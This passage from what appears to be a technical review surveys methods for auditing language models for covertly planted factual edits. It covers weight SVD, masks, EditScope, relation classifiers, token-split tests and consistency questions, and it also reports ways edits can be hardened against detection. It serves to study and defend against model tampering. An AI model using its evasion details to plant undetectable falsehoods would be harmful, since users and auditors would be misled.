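| Share of r in the largest piece | 97% | 64% | 10% |
| Share of r in the top 2 | 97% | 89% | 36% |
| Share of r in the top 15 | about 100% | 91% | 78% |
| New answer remains after removing 1 | 7% | 61% | 95% |
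| New answer remains after removing 2 | 5% | 7% | 66% |
| New answer remains after removing 15 | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The two measurements agree well. A ROME edit is concentrated mostly in one piece in GPT2-XL and two in GPT-J, but is spread over about fifteen in Llama 3.

An auditor can't calculate the match without r, so the figure of 0.98 is good evidence of where the edit is, but it isn't the accuracy of a detector. An auditor can see the size of each piece, so a more useful test would be to check whether the largest singular value of an edited matrix stands out from those of neighbouring layers. This looks most promising for GPT2-XL. In Llama 3, the edit is mixed with several pieces that came from training, and none of them has to be unusually large.

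Where an edit sits in the weights also depends on the editing method. Removing the largest piece from each of the six matrices that MEND changes eliminated the new answer in all GPT2-XL cases and 99% of GPT-J cases. DEED found MEND edits hard to classify from outputs, particularly on CounterFact, so checking the weights may reveal edits that are hard to detect from outputs. MEMIT results varied by model. Removing two pieces from each edited matrix left 32% of the new answers in place in Qwen2.5 7B, whereas removing ten left 72% in Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit edits were spread even more widely, across hundreds of pieces or more.

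The MEND experiment also shows how much ordinary processing depends on the leading pieces. GPT-J returned to its original answer 71% of the time when one piece was removed from each matrix, but only 11% of the time when two were removed, although hardly any of the new answers remained. A test that removes pieces will therefore also change the behaviour of unedited models.

Several edits to one matrix can share its leading pieces, so one unusual piece could come from more than one edit. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the leading pieces from GPT2-XL matrices that held several ROME edits. On the edited facts they wanted to keep, the resulting model agreed with the edited one only 21% of the time.

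### Counting distinct continuations

The third test measures how much a model's output changes when the largest pieces of the edited matrix are removed. It needs only the suspect model's weights and some text. Youssef and colleagues took 100 random passages of at least 50 characters from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They replaced the edited matrix with its bottom-rank approximations, which leave out the m largest pieces, for every m from 0 to 15. Each of the 16 versions continued each passage by five tokens, always choosing the most probable token. The score is the number of distinct continuations per passage, from 1 to 16. For example, a passage scores 2 if it gets one continuation for m from 0 to 3 and another for m from 4 to 15.

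In GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. In Llama 3, it was 1.36 and 1.84, respectively. The test therefore shows a difference in Llama 3 that the average cosine does not, though the difference is smaller than in GPT-J.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that edited facts are artificially prominent in the matrix, so removing the leading pieces affects it more. But this does not obviously explain why the removal alters continuations of unrelated text, which ROME's formula is designed to leave alone. The edits may have already changed those continuations, and removing the edits may have restored the earlier ones. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found evidence that ROME edits affect unrelated text in GPT2-XL. Single edits raised the model's average perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 17.8 to 44.5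 on Wikipedia text.

Collateral damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59. Edits in Llama 3 are also spread over more pieces, so many of the 16 versions contain part of an edit, and these partial edits may produce new continuations. If collateral damage accounts for much of the signal, an edit that caused less damage would be harder to detect. Measuring perplexity and distinct continuations on the same edited models would help show how much it contributes.

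Youssef and colleagues conclude that the count can distinguish edited from unedited weights, but they again give no threshold or error rate. Averages alone are not enough to calculate an error rate, which also depends on how much scores vary between models. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold for Llama 3 at 1.6, halfway between the two averages, and scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation between models is 0.1, the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of unedited models and misses fewer than 1% of edited ones. If it is 0.5, both error rates are about 32%.

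The experiment can't show which of these is closer to the truth because it has many edited versions of each model but only one unedited version. The spread among unedited scores therefore reflects differences between passages, while an auditor needs to know how much the score varies between unedited models, including fine-tuned ones. The edited layer is also unknown in a real audit, and some layers may naturally be more sensitive than others to losing their leading pieces.

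An auditor could set a threshold for each layer by scoring that layer in a few hundred fine-tuned relatives of the suspect model, assuming few of them contain edits. A threshold at the 99th percentile would hold the false positive rate at about 1% per layer. The auditor could then edit some of the relatives to measure recall. Scoring each GPT-J model would take a modest amount of computation, 44,800 five-token continuations (28 layers × 16 versions × 100 passages).

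### One mask for many edits

The score for distinct continuations treats each edited matrix separately. If different edits depend on the same weights, an auditor could learn from known edits where to look for unknown ones. Holmov and colleagues tested this by training a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask entry by entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

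For ROME, a single mask was trained on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, from ten CounterFact relations. The training loss rewards the mask for making the original object more probable than the new one, penalises it for removing more than 10% of the weights, and keeps the output close to the original model's. Because all the edits share the mask, it cannot adapt to any single fact.

Holmov and colleagues then applied the masks to edits not used in training. The original object became more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of ROME edits and 70% to 78% of MEMIT edits, depending on the model, compared with at most 2% and 7% without the mask. The ROME mask also worked on ten relations absent from its training, for 77% of edits in GPT2-XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 3B. Keeping the mask active while ROME made new edits reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

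This is strong evidence that many edits depend on some of the same weights, but those weights may not look unusual. In GPT2-XL, the mask removed 75% of the weights in one of the 1,600 rows of W, which correspond to output dimensions, and over 40% in four others. Most rows lost less than 10%. Only 18% of the removed weights were among those that ROME had changed most. The mask thus mainly removes weights that the edit barely altered, so an auditor who inspected them might find nothing odd.

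Holmov and colleagues attribute the sharing to later attention layers, which respond so strongly to the edited MLP's unusually strong signal that they suppress the original answer. At the edited layer of GPT2-XL, the MLP's contribution to the answer token's score was 35 times its normal size. In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and the main change was in attention at layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these attention spikes in both models. Holmov and colleagues suggest that classifiers of hidden states may learn to recognise this common pattern, but they did not build a detector.

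The simplest way to use the mask as a test for edits would be to apply it to the suspect model and see which answers change. An auditor could train the mask on edits made to a public relative of that model. Training the ROME mask took about 40 hours of GPU time. Applying it to the suspect model would not require the original weights, but the auditor would need a list of facts to try, and it isn't known whether a mask trained on one model works on its fine-tuned relatives.

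A test based on perplexity might not need such a list. Removing 10% of the weights from an unedited matrix should usually make predictions slightly worse, so an improvement would suggest an edit. After ROME edits, the mask lowered perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7 in GPT2-XL and from 8.07 to 7.76 in Qwen2.5 7B, but raised it from 9.59 to 10.14 in Llama 3.2. After MEMIT edits, it raised perplexity in all three models, so the test would at best detect ROME edits in some models.

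Either test would need results from masks applied to unedited models to establish its false positive rate, but Holmov and colleagues do not report those results.

The shared structure seems to extend beyond ROME and MEMIT. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained masks for five editors. In GPT2-XL, the masks restored the original top prediction for 78% of unseen AlphaEdit edits and 79% of MEMIT edits. In Llama 3 8B, they did so for 62% of MEMIT edits. The AlphaEdit result is the most interesting for detection because a mask might work on edits too dispersed to show up in the leading components of the SVD.

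Baser and colleagues also trained a short sequence of input vectors, placed before the prompt, to bring back the original answer without changing the weights. This worked for 80% of edited facts not seen in training. But when they applied the same approach to unedited models, the models recalled 54% more facts on average. A trained intervention can therefore change a model's answer to a factual question even when nobody has edited the model, which is a reason to test any such detector on unedited models before trusting it.

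## Recovering the altered fact from the edited weights

An auditor who has found a matrix that looks edited still has to find out which fact the edit changed. After a ROME edit, the matrix adds a vector r mainly when its input is the edited subject's key. This vector pushes the model towards the new object. An auditor who doesn't know the subject can't write a prompt that produces this key. EditScope, which Youssef and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains part of the model to produce a suitable input. The model then outputs the new object without any prompt about the fact.

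### How EditScope reads out the new object

The auditor first makes several hundred edits with known objects and keeps the edited matrix from each. Training repeats four steps:

1. Put one of the edited matrices into the model in place of W.
2. Give the model a fixed input of five newly added tokens, whose embeddings start as random vectors.
3. Calculate the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that edit's new object as the next token.
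4. Adjust the weights of one chosen layer to lower the loss, but leave the edited matrix alone.

The five input tokens are the same for every edit and only the matrix differs, so the model can output "Rome" for one example and "English" for another only by using information in the matrix. To examine a suspect model, the auditor inserts its edited matrix into the trained model, supplies the same five tokens, and reads the most probable next token. If the object has several tokens, as "High Voltage Software" does, this gives at most the first token.

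Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 matrices from 20 CounterFact relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop. Each matrix contained one edit. They tested on 300 edits from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations not used in training. At two seconds per ROME edit, an auditor could make the 700 edits for training and validation in under half an hour.

### Why the trained layer has to come at or before the edit

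For an input q, a matrix edited with ROME outputs

W′q = Wq + r × kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is close to zero for most inputs, so five random tokens barely activate the edit. Training an earlier layer changes q and can make the fraction much larger. Training the edited layer also works, because its attention weights and first MLP matrix help determine q. The layers after the edit need no training, since ROME has already chosen r to make them predict the new object.

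The same input has to work for hundreds of subjects with different keys, which is possible if the keys have something in common. Suppose that C is the identity matrix and two edits have the keys (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Training has to find an input like (0, 0, 2), which makes the fraction 1 for both edits, so that each edited matrix adds its own r in full. The input (1, −1, 0) makes the fraction 0.5 for the first edit and −0.5 for the second, which would push the model away from the second edit's object.

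In the GPT models, an edit moves most columns of W the same way, which suggests that the keys share a component. Llama 3 has no such imbalance, yet EditScope works almost as well on it, so any shared component must be less obvious. An auditor could test this explanation by comparing the keys of real subjects with the inputs that the trained layer produces.

Training a layer after the edit can't change q, so the result depends on whatever faint trace of r the random tokens produce, after any layers in between have processed it. Youssef and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they trained layers further past the edit.

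EditScope's success has been attributed mainly to overfitting, meaning that an edit makes its new object far more probable than it needs to be. Measurements by Holmov and colleagues support this for GPT2-XL. The unedited model gave original objects an average probability of 0.045, whereas edited models gave new objects 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average also rose about eightfold with ROME, but both values were below 0.001, so the increase is hard to interpret.

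### How often it finds the right object

For ROME edits, EditScope output the correct object 99.4% of the time in GPT2-XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. In the earlier version of the paper, accuracy was 2 points lower on unseen relations than on seen ones for GPT-J and 3 points lower for Llama 3.

Youssef and colleagues also tested editors that change several matrices. They inserted all the edited matrices together and trained only the layer before the first of them. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

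| Editor and model | Familiar relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |

The results for MEND are especially useful because DEED performed poorly on MEND edits on CounterFact. The MEMIT results on unseen relations are less certain, with standard deviations of 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 10 for Mistral. The paper suggests that better training settings might improve the Mistral result. EditScope almost always fails on AlphaEdit, which overfits less to the new object.

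EditScope can work even when the edit doesn't dominate the matrix. In Llama 3, the SVD component with the largest singular value matches r poorly, but EditScope still recovers nearly all the objects. This is an advantage over looking for one unusually large singular value.

The test on unseen relations is less demanding than it sounds, because the objects of those relations can still have appeared in training. For example, "French" can be someone's mother tongue, the language a person uses, or the language of a film. If training included "French" under one of these relations, EditScope may have learned to associate certain weight changes with that word. Withholding some objects from training under every relation would show how well EditScope recovers objects it hasn't seen.

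EditScope returns a token for every matrix, even an unedited one. Its accuracies apply only to edited matrices, so the auditor needs separate evidence of editing before trusting the answer. The auditor must also know which layer to examine, or train a separate version for each plausible layer. If the matrix contains several ROME edits, the most probable token can match only one of their objects.

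### Predicting the relation

An auditor who knows that someone planted the word "Rome" still can't tell whether the edit concerned a landmark's location, a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. In the earlier version of the paper, Youssef and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier to predict the edited relation from the matrix.

GPT-J's edited matrix has 67 million entries, far too many for a classifier trained on 50 edits per relation. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to 50 numbers. It subtracts the average of a set of matrices from each one, finds the directions in which the results vary most, and records how far each matrix lies along the first 50. The researchers used at most 100 edited matrices to find these directions. They then trained a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the 50 numbers for each relation and picks the relation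 with the highest sum. They tested it on another 50 edits per relation.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random selections of relations.

| Number of relations | Random baseline | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| 5 | 20 | 90 | 92 | 79 |
| 10 | 10 | 85 | 83 | 57 |
| 15 | 7 | 76 | 73 | 44 |
| 30 | 4 | 65 | 57 | 27 |

With 30 relations, the classifier does much better than chance in every model. In Llama 3, however, it is wrong nearly three times out of four, so an auditor would have to consider several of the highest-ranked relations.

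The classifier may partly be recognising types of object. The update depends on r, which depends on the new object, and edits about mother tongues all have languages as objects. If so, relations with the same type of object would be hard to tell apart. CounterFact has several groups of such relations, one of which includes a person's mother tongue, the language a person uses and the original language of a film.

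The YAGO results fit this explanation. With 15 relations, accuracy was 92% in GPT2-XL, 84% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 3, well above the CounterFact figures. The YAGO relations are more varied and include the river that another river flows into, an airport's code, and the director of a film. A breakdown of which relations the classifier confuses would test the explanation more directly.

### From the object and relation to the subject

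Suppose the suspect model contains the Eiffel Tower edit. EditScope outputs "Rome", and the relation classifier chooses "located in". The auditor then has two parts of the triple, (?, located in, Rome). Based on the accuracy for 30 relations, both parts would be right about 64% of the time in GPT2-XL and 26% in Llama 3 if the two methods' errors are independent.

The object can help correct the relation. Rome is a city, so the auditor can rule out relations that concern languages, sports or musical instruments. In the examples that Youssef and colleagues list, nine of the 31 CounterFact relations have a city as the new object. Choosing among nine relations is easier than choosing among 31, but the table's accuracy for ten relations probably overstates how well the classifier would do on these nine. The researchers chose those ten at random, whereas the nine share a type of object and are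 probably among the hardest to distinguish.

To find the subject, the auditor needs a list of candidates. With 2,000 candidate subjects and 31 relations, the auditor would have to try 62,000 prompts. Knowing the relation reduces this to 2,000, and knowing the object lets the auditor examine only the answers that name it. Suppose the suspect model places 40 of the 2,000 landmarks in Rome, and 38 of these locations match an encyclopedia. The auditor is left with the Eiffel Tower and one other landmark, which the model may have got wrong in training.

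This works well because the locations of landmarks are easy to check. If the edit had changed a little-known person's employer, the auditor might have no reliable source to check the model's answers against. The auditor would also have more answers to check if the edit's new object were a common one, such as English, which a model correctly gives as the mother tongue of many people. And if the edit corrected a fact, the new answer would match an up-to-date source, so the auditor would discard the edited subject. Classifying the remaining facts by confidence, as DEED does, could help in these cases, but it would introduce DEED's false positives.

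An auditor with the original weights can find the subject from ΔW. Without them, the auditor might be able to use the largest piece of W′ in place of ΔW in GPT2-XL, where that piece's output direction almost matches r. If its input direction also matches the edit's, multiplying the input direction by C would give an estimate of the edited key, which the auditor could compare with candidate subjects' keys. Youssef and colleagues measured only the output direction, so the input direction would need a separate test. The method is unlikely to work in Llama 3, where the edit is spread over many pieces.

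### Recovering the old answer

Once the auditor has the subject and relation, prompting the suspect model with them gives the new object. The old object is harder to find without the original model, but removing the leading components of the edited matrix often brings it back. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits, ten for each relation, by checking whether the model's next token after the removal matched the original model's.

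The best match rate was 94.5% in GPT2-XL after removing 11 pieces, 80% in GPT-J after removing 14, and 80% in Llama 3 after removing 15. With MEMIT, the best rate was only 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral, even when the researchers removed dozens of pieces. They chose how many pieces to remove by comparing outputs with the original model's. An auditor without the original model would need another way to choose, such as adding known edits to a related model and trying to remove them.

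Recovery can produce a plausible answer that isn't the original one. After an edit placed the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow, removing 11 pieces made GPT2-XL answer "Athens, Greece" again. Another edit placed National Highway 45 in Venezuela, and the same procedure changed the answer to "Mexico", but the unedited model had answered "Georgia". An auditor couldn't tell from the output that the first recovery had succeeded and the second had failed.

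The input vectors that Baser and colleagues trained can also recover the model's original prediction. A version made of ordinary text tokens is less accurate, recovering the original prediction for 49% of facts not used in training, but it works through an interface that accepts only text.

Training the vectors requires the model as it was before the training edits, but this need not be the original, unedited model. An auditor could write 1,000 further edits into a copy of the suspect model, use the suspect model itself as the "before" model, and train the vectors to undo those edits. The vectors might then undo the planted edit as well. Baser and colleagues always started from an unedited model, so it isn't known whether this would work.

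### Whether EditScope can do without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues present EditScope as a method for an auditor who doesn't have the original matrix W. Reading out a suspect's object requires only the suspect's matrix and the trained model, but training that model may require W. The researchers appear to have made all the training edits on the same unedited model as the test edits, and the earlier version of the paper explicitly assumes access to the original model, including W.

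The training matrices reveal W almost completely. Each is W plus a small update, so the average of all 600 is W plus the average update. PCA subtracts this average from the suspect matrix, which removes W and leaves the suspect's update minus the average update. The relation classifier therefore works on weight differences, although nobody explicitly subtracts the original weights.

EditScope has a similar dependence. In every training example, the output for the learned input q is the same vector Wq plus a multiple of that edit's r, so the trained layer can adapt to a constant Wq. If the suspect model comes from a different checkpoint (another saved version of the model), Wq changes and the trained model may interpret the output incorrectly.

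An auditor who holds W can subtract it from the suspect's matrix and learn more, including the edited subject. KSTER often fails to rank the true prompt first, so EditScope can still help identify the prompt. If the auditor knows that the edit concerned the Eiffel Tower and EditScope gives "Rome" as the object, they can discard every candidate prompt that the suspect doesn't answer with "Rome".

EditScope would be most valuable when the auditor has a public relative of the suspect but not its exact parent. The auditor could train EditScope on edits to the relative and then insert the suspect's matrix. The paper reports no such test. DEED's experiments suggest a suitable one, which is to train EditScope on edits to GPT-J and then try to read edits from its instruction-tuned descendant, GPT-JT.

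The relation classifier might transfer better than EditScope. Its input keeps only 50 directions out of 67 million, so a fine-tuning difference unrelated to those directions would shrink to about 0.1% of its size (√(50/67,000,000)). However, fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and it could affect some of the directions that the classifier uses.

An auditor with only the suspect could try making the training edits on it, but every training matrix would then contain both the planted edit and a new one. Because the loss would reward the model for outputting the new edit's object, training would teach it to ignore the planted object. The auditor could avoid this by first removing the leading pieces of W′ and making the training edits on what remains. In GPT2-XL, this removes most of the planted edit, so the result may be close enough to W for EditScope to work. In Llama 3, removing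 enough pieces to eliminate the edit would also remove more of what the matrix learned in training.

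## Testing whether a suspected fact holds across token splits and related questions

EditScope works on a matrix that the auditor already believes was edited. An auditor who instead suspects a particular fact can ask the model about it in unusual ways and check whether the answer stays the same. An editing method fits its change to particular inputs, usually one prompt and some short random texts containing the subject, whereas a model learns a fact in training from many different texts. An edited answer may therefore change on inputs where a learned answer would not. This test needs neither a reference model nor a collection of known edits.

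Rewording the question is the simplest variation, but edits made with current methods usually hold up under it. The method introduced in *SUIT* (2025) wrote CounterFact facts into Llama3 8B in batches of 100, and the edited model gave the new answer to 90% of paraphrased prompts. An auditor therefore has to move further from the editor's prompt, for example by splitting the same prompt into different tokens or by asking questions whose answers follow from the suspected fact.

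### One string, many token sequences

A tokenizer always divides a given string the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other divisions. Llama3's tokenizer splits "The novel 1984 was written by" into eight tokens, including " novel". The pieces "n", "ove" and "l" spell the same word, and anyone running an open model can feed it those pieces directly. Models train only on the normal split, but they still understand much of a text split in unusual ways.

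*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Toketive, a detector based on this property. In one example, an AlphaEdit edit made Llama3 name George R.R. Martin as the author of *1984*. The normal token split of the prompt produced Martin, but one unusual split produced George Orwell and another produced Michael Moorcock, who is neither the old answer nor the new one.

ROME's formula suggests this happens because splitting the subject's name differently changes its key, so the edit may add only a fraction of r, the vector that pushes the model towards the new answer. An unusual split also weakens a learned fact, but probably less, because other layers likely contribute to that fact too and training text contains misspellings and stray hyphens that split names in unusual ways.

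One of the paper's measurements fits this account badly. After MEMIT edits about real authors, the splits that brought back the old answer tended to have hidden states closer to the normal one than the splits that gave the new answer did. If a closer hidden state means a closer key, the formula predicts that the splits giving the new answer should be closer. Baser and colleagues present their method as a heuristic that works and do not claim to explain how models store facts.

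### How Toketive tests a fact

For each suspected fact, the auditor takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt with its normal split. Record the answer, and also the hidden state at the subject's last token, a third of the way through the layers.
2. Divide the prompt in some other way, and calculate the cosine similarity between the new hidden state and the recorded one.
3. Keep the split if the similarity is at least 0.3 but below 0.5. Continue until there are 20.
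4. Let the model complete the prompt from each of the 20 splits, always choosing the most probable token, and count the completions that contain the normal answer.
5. Flag the fact as edited if the answer recurs in less than 10% of them.

The similarity range is meant to exclude splits that hardly change the hidden state, which may still trigger the edit, and splits that change it so much that the model can't recall the fact, whether or not it was edited. To stay in the range, the sampler cuts the string more finely when the last ten similarities were too high on average and less finely when they were too low. It makes at most 300 attempts for each split it needs, then fills any gap with the splits closest to the range.

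Suppose a suspect model normally places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Of the 20 splits, one produces "Rome", eight produce "Paris" and eleven produce something else. The normal answer recurs in only 5% of splits, so the auditor flags the fact. For the Louvre, the normal answer is "Paris" and it recurs in seven splits, or 35%, so the auditor does not flag it. The eight "Paris" answers for the Eiffel Tower don't affect the decision, and the auditor would still have flagged that fact if the other 19 answers had all been nonsense.

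With 20 splits, the test flags a fact only if its answer recurs fewer than two times. If an edited answer has a 5% chance of recurring on each split, independently of the others, the test flags it 74% of the time. It also flags a learned answer with a 20% chance of recurring 7% of the time. The test therefore has to distinguish answers that almost never recur from answers that recur occasionally, and it can easily mistake a learned fact that is slightly more fragile than usual for an edited one.

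### Results on five models

Baser and colleagues tested Llama3 8B, Llama3.1 8B, OLMo2 13B, Tulu3 8B and Tulu3.1 8B. Both Tulu models are derived from Llama 3.1, so the set is less varied than it looks. The facts came from six datasets, including CounterFact. Five of the six methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE and CoME) were locate-and-edit methods. The sixth, LTU, makes a model unlearn a fact and give a reply such as "unknown". This makes 180 combinations of model, dataset and method. The researchers chose the similarity range and the 10% threshold using one combination and left both unchanged for the other 179.

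They tested every fact once on the edited model and once on the original. The edited and unedited examples therefore have the same subject and wording, so a detector cannot score well by recognising topics. This is a better control than in some of the classifier experiments.

Toketive's mean F1 score was 84.2%. The researchers compared it with three simpler detectors. One chose splits by lexical distance, the number of tokens that have to change to turn one sequence into the other, and scored 66.7%. Another used random splits. The third scored 60.8% using the gradient norm, the overall size of the weight change that training on the prompt would call for. This signal comes from FUMA, a method for identifying what a model has unlearned.

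The table gives two percentages for each detector, the share of edited facts it flagged and the share of unedited facts it flagged.

| Detector | Llama3, CounterFact | OLMo2, CounterFact | Tulu3.1, World Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toketive | 87 and 15 | 89 and 17 | 45 and 6 |
| Lexical distance | 62 and 12 | 72 and 13 | 22 and 5 |
| Random splits | 41 and 2 | 46 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| Gradient norm | 100 and 100 | 23 and 23 | 97 and 93 |

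The gradient norm gave almost no information about whether a fact had been edited. On most models it flagged nearly every fact, and on OLMo2 with CounterFact it flagged the same small share of edited and unedited facts. Its F1 score looks respectable only because flagging every fact in a balanced set gives an F1 of 66.7%. The lexical detector has the same score, but it does separate edited from unedited facts. Baser and colleagues adapted the gradient signal to work without the original model or a set of candidates, so the adapted version's failure is weak evidence against FUMA itself.

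Toketive's false positive rate averaged about 12% over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, which is a serious problem if edits are rare. The gradient detector's false positive rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it was tested on only about 30 facts per combination. If Toketive was too, its average is fairly reliable, but its rate for any one combination could easily be off by several percentage points.

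Random splits may suit some audits better than Toketive. Across the five models on CounterFact, they caught about 41% of edits with a false positive rate of just under 1%. They flagged edited facts at more than 40 times the rate of unedited ones, while Toketive's ratio was less than six. The ratio for random splits is imprecise because it depends on a handful of false alarms. Their false positive rate also rose to 27% on RippleEdits facts in Llama3. The researchers chose the 10% threshold for Toketive's similarity range. Many random splits barely disturb the model, so a learned answer should recur often, and a higher threshold might catch more edits without many more false alarms.

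Toketive performed worst on World Facts, a set of general-knowledge questions, because the test depends on the new answer often disappearing under random token splits, and these answers usually persisted. After MEMIT edits to Tulu3.1, the new answer appeared in 56% of random splits on World Facts, compared with 19% on CounterFact. With AlphaEdit, the World Facts figure was 68%.

The published rates average over all six methods, so they may be too high for the five editors. On the other five datasets, LTU's replacement answer survived in fewer than 7% of random splits, so unlearned facts were probably the easiest to flag. The experiment included no MEND or MALMEN edits. Because these editors mostly change the last few layers, a different split may not avoid their edits.

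Toketive can also recover the pre-edit answer. It ranked that answer first for 60.9% of facts and in the top five for 74.5%.

### What a learned fact has to survive

Baser and colleagues measured the false positive rate only on facts that the unedited model answered correctly. An auditor's list may also include obscure facts that the model recalls unreliably and errors that it learned in training. The model's answers in these cases are likely to be more fragile than its answers about well-known facts, and the auditor has particular reason to test the errors, since they look exactly like planted falsehoods. Testing false answers from an unedited model would show how often Toketive wrongly flags them as edits.

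The unedited examples also came from models with no edits at all, whereas most of the facts on an auditor's list will be untouched facts inside an edited model. A large batch of edits can disturb neighbouring facts, and a disturbed fact may be fragile even though nobody meant to change it. If the test flags such a fact, it points to the wrong one, though whether the auditor should count this as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the audit.

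An editor can make the new answer more robust by editing on more splits. In one experiment on Llama3, Baser and colleagues used MEMIT to suppress facts, searched for splits that still gave the old answer, and applied MEMIT again to those. After four iterations, the share of splits that brought back the old answer fell from 32% to 4%, but the damage to closely related facts was 8.6 times as great. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the share down to 8%, with 5.2 times the damage. These results suggest that Toketive would have lower recall on such edits, but they don't measure it, because they count splits where the old answer returns, while Toketive counts splits where the new one survives.

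The auditor must be able to feed token IDs to the model and read its hidden states, which rules out ordinary commercial interfaces. Computation is a smaller obstacle. In the worst case, one fact takes 6,000 short runs to find the splits, plus 20 completions. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser and colleagues list the many completions per fact as a drawback of the recovery stage, which uses another 50 splits. An auditor who only wants a label can skip that stage.

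DEED needs labelled edits from a known editor, but Toketive used the same threshold for every editing method in the study. This is Toketive's main advantage for an auditor who does not know how the model was edited.

### Questions whose answers follow from the fact

If an edit changes a model's answer about which city the Eiffel Tower is in from Paris to Rome, but the model still answers that the tower is in France, the two answers contradict each other. An auditor can look for such contradictions through any interface that accepts text.

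*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such contradictions. An editor searches for weights that produce the new object after a particular prompt, without constraining the answer to a different prompt, such as one about the tower's country. Many sets of weights therefore meet this goal equally well, and some produce "Italy" for the country while others produce "France". The set the editor finds depends on details of the editor and the model that nobody chose for this purpose.

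Researchers have measured the problem since 2023, when the benchmark MQuAKE began testing edited models on questions that take several steps to answer. RippleEdits followed in 2024, and ROME averaged below 50% on it, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). *PropMEND* (2025) describes the types of question in RippleEdits. Some ask about a fact that follows logically from the edit. For example, if an edit gives Anna a brother called Ben, then Anna must be Ben's sister. Others ask about something one step beyond the edit's new object, such as Italy when the new object is Rome, or refer to the subject indirectly, such as by calling the Eiffel Tower "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built".

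*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results for MEMIT on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among only the edits that succeeded on the direct question.

| Type of question | LLaMA-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical by-product of the edit | 19 | 6 |
| One step beyond the new object | 45 | 39 |
| Same question, with another name for the subject | 100 | 100 |
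| Other facts about the subject | 65 | 41 |

Only 44 of the LLaMA-3 edits succeeded, so the percentages for that model are rough. Asking about the subject under another name is useless for detecting edits, because every successful edit passed this test. Asking about what logically follows from the fact looks much more promising, provided that unedited models answer those questions correctly.

The last row suggests a different test, which is to check whether the model favors the new object when asked about the subject's other properties. Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models such questions, and the models ranked the new object above the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, as if "Rome" were a better answer than "iron" when asked what the tower is made of. When they asked about the edited property of a different subject, this happened in only 18% to 21% of cases. The key depends mostly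 on the subject, so the edit adds r whichever of the subject's properties the question is about. An auditor could ask ten questions about the tower and count how often "Rome" outranks the right answer. The auditor would need to compare this count with counts for learned facts, since "Rome" might also outrank the right answer to some questions about the Colosseum.

### When the model reasons its way to consistency

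Ye and colleagues also found that edits carry over much better in ordinary chat. When they applied older editing methods to recent chat models and asked complex questions, a high proportion of the answers reflected the edit, and more capable models did better. A chat model can first write that the tower is in Rome and then work out that Rome is in Italy, so the edit only has to change the first step.

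The form of the question can affect whether an auditor sees a contradiction. If a capable model is allowed to reason at length, there may be none to see. An unfinished sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" requires an immediate answer, so the model can't combine facts in writing first. But unedited models will also make more mistakes without that chance to reason, so the format that exposes the most edits may also produce the most false alarms.

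The position of the edited fact in the chain may also matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the first and second steps separately on GPT-J. When the edited fact comes first, the question names the tower, so the model computes a key close to the one the editor used. When it comes second, the model must first identify the tower, and may do so only after the edited layer. The edit would then have little effect, and the model might give the old answer.

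An edited model that places the tower in Rome may well leave it out when asked to name Rome's landmarks. Editing researchers use such reversed questions, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes them from a benchmark called BAKE. Failing one is limited evidence of an edit, though, because models often fail to reverse facts they learned in training too, a weakness known as the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of relations. Some developed an internal structure that let them infer reversed facts and helped them stay consistent after an edit. Models without it failed at both. A failed reversal may therefore be due more to the model than to any edit. It is better evidence when the model can reverse similar facts,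 such as the locations of other famous landmarks.

### How often unedited models contradict themselves

A contradiction is a sign of editing only if unedited models rarely contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that unedited models do so even on simple questions, for instance by giving different dates for one event. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* also showed, using trained input vectors, that unedited models store many facts that they don't output when given a plain prompt. A wrong answer about the tower's country could be a failure of this kind.

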